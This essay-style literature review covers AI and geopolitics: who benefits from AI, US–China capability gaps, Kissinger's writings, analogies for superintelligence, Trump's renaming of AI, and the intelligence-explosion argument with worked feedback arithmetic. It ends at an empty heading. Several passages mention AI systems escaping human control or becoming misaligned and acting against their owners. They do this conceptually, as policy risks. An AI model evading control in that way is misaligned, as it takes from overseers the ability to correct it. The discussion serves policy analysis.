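Horowitz uses the history of the aircraft carrier to warn the United States that a leading force finds it hard to argue for major change because it is already winning. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy had the best battleships in the world and wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval war. Similarly, an air force that has spent decades on expensive manned aircraft might be slow to accept that swarms of cheap drones do the job better.

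The effect of a weapon also depends on who else has it. Machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them, but when both sides did, along with barbed wire, they helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. So an armed force that gains a lot from AI against a weak opponent might gain very little against an equal one.

Horowitz did not predict whether AI would narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak armed forces. He expected military AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap if it resembled commercial AI. If it came from specialised defence research, or if the computing power became too expensive for all but the richest, he expected the leaders to pull further ahead. He was writing about narrow AI, four years before ChatGPT. The strongest models now come from private companies, which favours rapid spread, but most countries cannot afford to train them, so the rich have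 an advantage. Military AI software may therefore spread quickly while the capacity to run it on a large scale stays where the chips are.

### Could AI change what counts as power?

Ding and Horowitz mostly ask who will get more out of a new technology, whereas CSET, the research centre that helped make the case for chip controls, asks which national assets the technology will make valuable. *National Power After AI*, its 2021 report, warns strategists against treating AI as something that only makes existing aircraft and businesses 10 per cent better. It compares major innovations to changes in the environment, from which a country can gain or lose without having done anything. Railways, for example, were a windfall for countries that already had the raw materials for steel.

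It is hard to know in advance which assets will rise in value. CSET suggested that AI's need for data might favour authoritarian states, which already collect a lot of data on their citizens. Surveillance records may well help a government build better surveillance, but the models that now matter most were trained largely on text and code. Spare generating capacity looks like a better example. Twenty years ago, a country with far more capacity than it needed would have looked wasteful, but it would now be an attractive place for data centres. CSET's approach explains such changes well in hindsight but offers few testable predictions.

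Pruet and colleagues consider how AI could change force and deterrence, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its rivals. Their most vivid example concerns submarines. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on missile submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, the field would advance as much by 2040 as it would otherwise have in a century, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. No AI system has produced such a breakthrough, and Pruet and colleagues present it as a possibility to prepare for. Even with faster research, a country would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

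A small advantage in computing power might have a sudden effect, because some plans contain traps, which are moves that look good until several steps later. A planner who can see five steps ahead will fall into a trap that closes at the sixth, while one who can see seven ahead will avoid it and can set similar traps for others. Getting from five steps to seven may take only somewhat more compute, but it changes which side can deceive the other. This argument fits a game with fixed rules better than a war, where neither side knows the position of all the forces and bad information might limit a planner long before a shortage of compute did.

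Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. They do not claim to know, and they warn that a country that spent heavily on the wrong kind of AI would fall behind one that had invested more wisely. They propose an index called "National Inference Compute" to measure the AI output a country can sustain.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. It sells the output of computing power, and governments that saw computing power as a measure of national strength would buy more of it and make it easier to build data centres. The paper also concludes that AI companies have an essential role in explaining the technology to governments. Most of the eighteen experts it thanks are current or former officials or scholars, including Horowitz, but one is OpenAI's chief economist. The paper is still more cautious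 than an advertisement. It quotes researchers who think AI could slow science by making wrong theories more useful, and it acknowledges that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

Stokes leaves aside whether AGI is coming and supposes that it is imminent or already here. He identifies five mechanisms through which it could affect the balance between the United States and China:

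- boosted economic growth and productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

The first three correspond to the economic, informational and military instruments of power described earlier. The others distinguish Stokes's framework because they allow for AGI making its owner weaker. A government might build AGI first and then lose control of it, or find that the technology has divided its society. Stokes wants Washington to prepare programmes that cushion the social effects, and he lists them alongside the measures aimed at China.

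He also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if the United States could copy AGI soon enough for the copy to matter, in which case China could presumably do the same. His report is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate permanently, and he says himself that AGI would not automatically bring dominance.

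### Three questions and eight futures

Much of the disagreement about AI policy comes from unstated assumptions. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman try to make them explicit in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long period, impressive at some things and poor at others. They also ask whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly or will find it slow and expensive to catch up, and whether China is racing to the frontier or spending its money elsewhere, expecting to imitate later.

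Three questions with two answers each give eight possible worlds. AI becomes superintelligent in four of them and levels off in the other four. Within each group, copying is either easy or hard, and China is either racing or not.

Sullivan and Feldman consider a world in which superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing to build it. Even a small lead could then be decisive, so they think Washington might have to consider a second Manhattan Project, perhaps using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect data centres against theft and sabotage. It would also have to choose between one central project, which would be easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might reach superintelligence sooner. The American and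 Chinese governments would share an interest in keeping control of their AI systems, but any agreement to slow down would be fragile because each could gain by breaking it.

In a race to superintelligence where copying is easy, a secret national project loses most of its point, because rivals soon have whatever it builds. Private laboratories also struggle to raise money, since few investors will pay for discoveries that competitors can reproduce. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States should still race, but defensively, while strengthening its computer networks, infrastructure and defences against biological attack. Chip controls become useless if China can make good chips of its own, and they only slow China down if it copies by other means, such as theft or distillation.

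If all three answers are reversed, AI levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing. Sullivan and Feldman's reasoning on each question then supports spreading AI at home and getting American systems into use abroad before Chinese ones. This is the world that Ding's theory fits best. Country B would do well in it, while a second Manhattan Project would mostly waste money.

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the questions depend on one another more than a diagram with eight boxes suggests. American export controls make copying harder, and China's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving. They expect China would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. The framework is also designed for American policymakers. A government in Delhi or Paris would probably replace the question about China with one about whether either leading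 country will keep selling to it.

### What the figures show so far

A single ranking of countries in AI would hide differences in the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it and their hardware. RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, has modelled two competing economies and tracks these gaps separately. The model is meant to show when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. For example, a country with better AI might earn money to buy more chips and use them to train even better AI, until its rival can no longer compete.

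The gap in quality between American and Chinese models appears to be small. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates it at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while the United States was tightening its export controls. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, gives the same figure. The two pieces make much the same argument in similar words, so they are best counted as one estimate. Both oppose the current American strategy. A lag in months also does not account for unreleased models or show how much of the catching up came from distillation.

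If the estimate is roughly right, it counts against the assumption that rivals find good models hard to reproduce. Asia Society also points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But even if rivals can copy today's models quickly, they might struggle to match a much more capable system, especially if that system helped to build its successor.

The United States has a clearer lead in the number of notable models. Segal reports that it produced 40 in 2024, while China produced 15 and Europe three. Negele and colleagues estimate that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

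Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. According to The Cipher Brief, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. Open-weight models limit how far behind anyone needs to be. If a good Chinese model trails the best American one by three months and its developer releases the weights, a small country with enough chips is also three months behind, without having trained anything. This resembles the rapid spread that Horowitz thought would narrow the gap between strong and weak countries. Releasing weights also gives China influence, since people who build on a Chinese model may keep using Chinese software.

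The United States is far ahead in hardware and money. It has about five times China's share of the world's AI computing performance, on the figures given earlier. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. This comparison overstates the American lead, because China's government and large companies pay for much that does not count as private investment. Even so, such a large gap in spending has produced a surprisingly small gap in quality. Either the extra American money has yet to take effect, or much of what it buys soon becomes available to others.

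The United States and China also invest differently. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the United States as tying its hopes of growth to frontier AI, and China as making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products, in keeping with its policy of diffusion. These approaches amount to a test of the rival theories, but the results will take years to appear if Ding is right about how slowly such technologies take effect.

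For now, claims about deployment rest on weak evidence. The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead, noting that it accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined, and has a chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, with more than 100 million daily users. But most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, and a chatbot's popularity reveals little about productivity. Pruet and colleagues' estimate that about one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models has the same drawback, because a worker who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user even if the firm has changed nothing else.

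The relevant measure for Ding's theory is the share of a country's output that comes from firms that have reorganised around AI. User counts and downloads are poor substitutes. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them, which is the opposite of the view in The Cipher Brief. According to Negele and colleagues, Europe is probably somewhat behind the United States in AI adoption.

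Military use of AI has gone beyond experiments. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that no armed force had yet used AI in a way that amounted to a military innovation, and the best American example was Project Maven, a programme to analyse video from drones. AI-enabled weapons have since appeared on the battlefield in Ukraine. Pruet and colleagues note that unmanned systems there have cast doubt on whether large, expensive weapons can survive. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", intended to move technologies such as AI quickly from companies to the armed forces. This evidence does not show how much AI contributed to any result in battle, as distinct from cheap drones and good intelligence.

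The American armed forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. At the same time, Segal reports, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about using its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The United States thus had the most compute, a capable model and a military use for it, but the government and Anthropic could not agree on what the armed forces should be allowed to do with it.

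## How do statesmen and strategists describe an intelligence greater than the human?

Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, worried about what AI would do to the people using it, whereas arguments about chips and shipyards treat it as something a state uses. He made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear weapons. He took up AI in his nineties, first in an essay and then in two books with co-authors from the technology world.

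### Machines that do not explain themselves

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Kissinger recalls a conference session on AI that he nearly skipped because it lay outside his usual concerns. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program, AlphaGo, later beat the world's best players with moves no human had thought of. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess and in a few hours reached a level of skill that had taken people 1,500 years.

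Kissinger places these programs in a history of how people explain the world. Printing helped the search for evidence displace religious doctrine, and the Enlightenment made reason the test of a belief. If a machine reaches right answers in a way nobody can follow, people can know something without being able to give reasons for it. They would have to take the machine's answers on trust, much as they once took doctrine. Kissinger wondered whether humanity might share the fate of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui describes the irony of a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought overtaking the philosophy behind it.

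Kissinger also worried that AI might misread its instructions because it lacks context, as when Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a friendly 19-year-old, turned racist. He worried too that people might change to suit the machines. Go players used to look for lessons in the game as well as victories, but the Go program's only purpose was to win.

The essay is weaker on how AI works. Kissinger writes that automation deals with means, whereas AI "establishes its own objectives". But AlphaGo's programmers gave it the objective of winning, and it found the means itself. The distinction matters because a machine with surprising methods needs testing and supervision, while one with its own goals might resist both. His worry about explanations holds up better today. Chatbots will now explain any answer on request, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

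Kissinger asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to relate AI to humanistic traditions. The commission described earlier, which his friend Eric Schmidt later chaired, focused mainly on keeping the United States ahead of China.

*The Age of AI* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, extends the problem of explanation to science. One of its examples is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found by training a model on about two thousand molecules and having it search for others that would kill bacteria. The model picked out patterns that chemists had not noticed and perhaps could not have described. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the historian Niall Ferguson quotes the book's question of whether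 people who make such discoveries are advancing towards knowledge or whether it is "receding from us". The answer may not matter to a patient who recovers, but it should matter to a government, which has to justify its decisions to the people who bear the consequences.

ChatGPT had made the subject urgent by 2023. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, reports a television interview in which Kissinger, then 99, said he was trying to draw attention to AI as he had to nuclear weapons. But he also called AI "a totally new problem intellectually" and said that in earlier arms races one could at least form plausible theories about how to prevail. He died that November, after trying to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI.

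### More like them, or more like us?

Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, finished Kissinger's last book, *Genesis* (2024), after his death. The book tells people to prepare for a time when they will "no longer be the only or even the principal actors on our planet", in a passage The Washington Times (2024) quoted from an advance copy. Mitchell Reiss, a former American diplomat, writes in his Spectator review, *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025), that people might stop deciding how to run the economy, how to conduct politics, and whether to fight or make peace.

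None of this requires a machine to seize power. Kirkus Reviews' short notice of *Genesis* highlights a machine that always makes the correct choice. The reviewer writes that people and their leaders might object to giving up their free will to it, while autocrats might be rather interested. Even an elected leader would find such a machine hard to overrule, because the public would ask why the leader had done so each time the result was bad.

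*Genesis* poses a central choice, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" Becoming more like machines could mean connecting brains to computers, or engineering a hereditary line of people better suited to working with AI. Kissinger and his co-authors consider such redesign undesirable. It could split humanity into lines of vastly unequal power, and it would leave people dependent on a nonhuman intelligence for their own thinking.

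They would rather make the machines more human by teaching them human values and rules. Because they believe no culture should dictate to another, machines would learn different legal, moral and religious rules for each country and ideally for each user, within common limits. They would prefer that nobody build an AGI that surpasses human intelligence until it is properly aligned with the human species. They reject training an AI to understand people and then "hoping that it respects us".

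The first option would take too long by the book's own timetable. Reiss reports that *Genesis* gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right, and a child engineered today would still be in primary school when that decade ended. The blog Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection to the book's cautious optimism about brain–computer interfaces, saying the book must overestimate the interfaces or underestimate how fast AI is advancing.

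The second option would not protect people merely by making machines resemble them. *Genesis* compares humanity's preparedness for AI to the Aztecs' preparedness for the conquistadors, who were as human as the Aztecs. A machine would have to care about the people it affects, or be unable to act against them, and either would be harder to achieve than a human manner. Teaching each country's machines that country's rules might also teach them its disputes with other countries.

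A third course would be not to build such machines. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie accept that research will continue because so much money, ego and power are at stake. People have to choose between the two courses in *Genesis* only if that political forecast is right.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the book achieves. Kirkus found "astute if often oddball insights" in it. Reiss was moved by its warning but doubted its proposals for international control. He asked, for example, whether a world body that licensed AI would share the benefits with governments that wanted the technology to suppress dissent. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor called the book vague and said its account of current AI was years out of date. The reviewer also could not tell whether the authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy, but still considered the book somewhat important because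 leaders who respect Kissinger may take the danger more seriously.

The Nixon Foundation (2025) quotes Schmidt as saying that before Kissinger "none of us were talking about" what AI would do to governance, society and identity. That may be true of Schmidt's own circle, but *Genesis* refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superintelligence for years.

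### Comparisons and the policies they suggest

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so writers compare it to something familiar, and the comparison usually implies a policy. If AI is like the atomic bomb, a government might want its own Manhattan Project, an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or controls on advanced chips like those on uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons.

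AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, AI has thousands. Private companies lead its development, and its software is hard to see and easy to copy. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and publishing a model's weights for anyone to run has no nuclear equivalent. No AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. For superintelligence, the most important difference is that a bomb does not choose its target.

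Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that it provides a vocabulary for rivalry, makes bold proposals respectable and offers lessons even where the similarity fails. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and China might see an American plan for AI in the same way. This warning is useful, but few comparisons could fail Hatz's standard if both similarities and differences count in their favour.

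Writers who draw on the history of nuclear weapons tend to look to deterrence and treaties, while those who draw on the history of nuclear power look to the rules that require operators to show in advance that a plant is safe, report incidents and carry insurance. Hatz finds the works on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic, whereas the literature on nuclear weapons is not.

Ferguson uses the comparison to argue for détente. He likens America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly between 1945 and 1949 and thinks China has good reason to be afraid. His chief evidence is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that protects critical networks. He wants the two countries to slow their race and use their joint lead to stop models this powerful from spreading. He compares the AI companies to the five families in *The Godfather*, who fight over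 a new market while the authorities look on. He proposes that the companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

Ferguson also warns that "an alien intelligence that did not have to invade Earth" could destroy humanity. His remedy fits a weapon better than an alien, because although slowing down would help against both, a rule that left the strongest models in American and Chinese hands would not protect either country from its own models. He notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors, which suggests that people put the destructive use of a technology first. But a reactor is a far bigger project than a warhead, and chatbots reached the public before they reached most armies.

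The alien and Kissinger's conquistadors both picture AI as a new species. Ferguson takes another version from the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who asks whether people are now in the position of horses. The United States had about 20 million farm horses at some point between 1910 and 1920, and 1.6 million in 1974. The number fell without anyone making war on horses, because engines did their work and people stopped breeding them. Lowenstein argues that a weaker creature prospers while a cleverer one needs it, but may face ruin soon after that need ends. The natural policy is not to create the cleverer creature until somebody knows how to make it value people, and he says nobody does.

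But evolution gave every species a drive to survive and reproduce, whereas an AI system's tendencies come from its training, and it cannot run without chips and electricity. People also have some say in whether AI is built, while horses had none in whether people built tractors. Ferguson cites Seb Krier's economic argument that a person keeps some advantage as long as a human working with AGI does even slightly better than AGI alone, but he notes that Krier does not say how long that will last.

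Some writers go further and describe AI as a god. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, wrote of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023 and called for the race towards it to slow down. Two months later the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of 2026, which Ferguson also cites, warns against building a new Tower of Babel. Describing AI as a god exaggerates its powers, because a very intelligent machine would still lack facts that nobody had collected and would still need electricity, which costs money. The description also makes it seem that the only choices are to obey AI or never to make it, and people who think it infallible may stop checking its work.

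Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Statesmen may find this the easiest picture to use, because governments are used to estimating another country's numbers and judging whose side it is on. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI first. But unlike a country, a model can be stolen and copied overnight, and the copies may all share the same blind spots. Amodei concedes that the geniuses would still have to wait for experiments and permits. The comparison also leaves out that countries have interests of their own and rarely accept being owned by others.

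Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution leads to the mildest policies, such as training workers, spreading the technology and helping people who lose their jobs. The comparison fits what AI has done so far, but it would fail if AI became able to do the inventing, because people invented the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

### "Super Intelligence" as the official name

President Trump favours the industrial comparison, but his name for AI comes from the more alarming literature. On 22 September 2026 he announced that his administration would call it "super intelligence", or SI. Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’* quotes him objecting that the words "artificial intelligence" are like "fake news".

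The order Trump signed a week later requires federal agencies to use the new name in letters, websites and policy papers, and states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old one. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute and places no duties on companies. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who says "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

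In practice the order has mostly changed labels. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the renamed office kept its existing programmes, and that the Marine Corps told its personnel the rules on security, privacy and responsible use had not changed. A month after the order, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* that immigration authorities were writing of "SI-powered" surveillance in their tenders, while officials, including the defence secretary, still said AI out of habit.

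Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the same definition that existing law gives artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the legal wording, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". That definition includes an ordinary spam filter but might exclude a system that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own goals. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt it.

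Trump said that President Xi "loves" the name "super intelligence". China replied, in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), that it respects the American choice and that the two sides can seek consensus as the technology develops. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's reaction. According to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, the Chinese account of the summit calls the planned talks an "AI dialogue", with the next round in November. The difference in terms could matter there, because an American proposal about super intelligence might concern either today's chatbots or machines that nobody has built, and a Chinese negotiator would have to ask which.

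In the United States, the government's use of "Super Intelligence" for existing AI makes it harder to discuss an intelligence greater than the human. Officials who want to say that such an intelligence does not exist yet, or should not, no longer have an approved word for it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a bill, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In the government's new vocabulary, the bill sounds like a ban on ordinary AI such as spam filters.

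The name also makes the companies look more impressive. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, objects that it exaggerates what current AI can do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing".

### Is superintelligence the wrong thing to plan for?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the older idea misleads people as well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, as fast as organisations can absorb it, with people still in control. They argue that power over the environment is what matters, and that humans have always gained it from their tools and can go on gaining it from AI. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse.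 They oppose limiting AI to a few hands, the way non-proliferation limits nuclear weapons, because that creates single points of failure.

The slow spread of AI through offices, described earlier, supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but Mythos is a harder case for their argument. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital does not have to wait for the hospital to adopt anything. Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who observes that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to find and patch them all. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders can use the same tools, and Anthropic did give more than 50 large organisations early access to Mythos. Anthropic estimates that these organisations have six to 18 months before others match the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for AI's benefits, which depend on adoption, than for some of its dangers.

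James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that people can base a strategy on something they cannot conceive of. Kissinger came close to admitting as much in 2023, when he said that earlier arms races had at least allowed plausible theories of how to win. Rendall and colleagues compare the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and fieldmice. If the gap were that wide, a defence ministry would have little hope of outwitting a superintelligence.

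A threat can be hard to picture and still be probable. Before AlphaGo's matches, nobody could have predicted its winning moves, but anyone who had followed its progress could reasonably have bet that it would win. An Aztec official who failed to imagine the Spaniards was still in danger from them. The Go example is limited because AlphaGo had a record to judge by and Go has fixed rules. Whether superintelligence is probable has to be argued from evidence about how AI is improving, and our inability to picture it isn't evidence for or against.

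Fearon's doubt also applies more to plans to build a superintelligence and use it to dominate rivals than to plans to delay building one or demand tests first. A government seeking dominance this way has to assume a good deal about what the machine could do and whom it would obey, whereas it can delay or demand tests without knowing what the machine would do.

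## Can AI take over the work of its own developers?

The main argument for expecting superintelligence soon is that AI could take over the research that improves AI. It goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who was chief statistician on Alan Turing's codebreaking team in the Second World War. His 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Many people who accept his argument today conclude nearly the opposite.

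### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". The version on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends there, but the fuller passage on Bookmate adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

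The early steps of Good's argument hold almost by definition, but the conclusion needs further assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good implicitly assumes the process can be repeated, with each machine designing a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works through the mathematics. Even if the process can be repeated, each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find. Good also starts from a machine that is already far more capable than people, without explaining how anyone would build it.

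AI researchers are divided on whether the argument works. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked them about a version in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this version was broadly correct at between 41 and 60 per cent. The median answer had barely changed since 2016.

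### Replacing the researchers

The modern form of the argument starts from existing systems rather than an ultraintelligent machine, and considers what happens as these systems take over more of their developers' work. A prominent recent version appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

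An AI that can do a researcher's work in effect gives the company that owns it more researchers, who help build a better AI that does more of the work, faster. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas it usually takes years to get factories ready to make better chips. They estimate that one leading company's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reached expert level without costing more to run than it does now. These companies employ thousands of researchers. Progress would not speed up in proportion, though, because many of the AI researchers would duplicate each other's work and some research has to be done in sequence.

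### The arithmetic of feedback

If AI does all the research, and the rate of research is proportional to software capability, progress speeds up when AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists express this balance as r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once.

Suppose r is 1.2. Doubling the AI's capability then requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The next doubling requires that larger total to grow by the same factor, so it takes 1.78 times as much new research as the last one. But the AI now does research twice as fast, so the work takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

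If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | about 10 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. If r is below 1, the software still reaches that level, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about four and a half years for an r of 1.2. The acceleration before that date is worth taking seriously even if capability can't become infinite.

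Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of three subfields of AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that, at such values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other obstacle appeared. A more recent paper, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), puts the equivalent figure lower, at 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last, while at the top it takes about two-thirds as long.

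The historical evidence is compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a slowdown. It also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Machines might find ideas that people missed, or they might use up the ideas they can find easily and then have difficulty finding the rest.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes full automation, but Tadepalli's model allows some tasks to remain with people. It separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, leaving too little compute for each. To illustrate the problem, Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development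 of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard economic model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo him at AI research, which seems unlikely.

An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each uncertain quantity from a range of plausible values. That figure mostly reflects ignorance about how fast efficiency is improving, on which estimates differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not the compute they would need for training and experiments.

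Experiments need a lot of computing power, because researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone probably couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, the need for computing power is much less of an obstacle. AI companies could help settle the matter by publishing data on their experiments.

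Developers are also running short of human writing to train on. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but in biology, testing an attempt may mean waiting for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could accelerate first in a narrow range of work that computers can check easily, and might never accelerate elsewhere. A country might then get much better software and mathematics within a year, while its hospitals and shipyards changed little.

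Some gains also run out. Software that uses half of a chip's potential, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as AI exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and has to wait for progress on the others.

Ord adds that each trip round the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. When a microphone is too close to a speaker, the sound gets louder in steps, because it has to travel back to the microphone before each increase. For AI, the delay can be months. Ord shows that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

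In the example with an r of 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months, about how long a large training run can take now. If every new model needed such a run and was twice as capable as the last, the acceleration would stop there, a little over two years after it began. Capability would then double four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase, until it approached some other limit. Developers might shorten the wait between models by improving an existing one through post-training instead of starting again. Ord warns that such growth could still be dangerous. An AI that made progress ten times faster, without accelerating further, would produce ten years' worth of progress every year.

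The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that the idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas get harder to find and a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Rendall and colleagues list the paper among what might be the strongest sceptical arguments. The formula already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which lowers r, so that objection succeeds only if r turns out to be below 1. The objection about slow parts is stronger because the formula ignores them. Both objections are more effective against superintelligence arriving in a few months than against a few years of unusually fast progress, and such progress would be enough to matter to a government.

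### What the companies report

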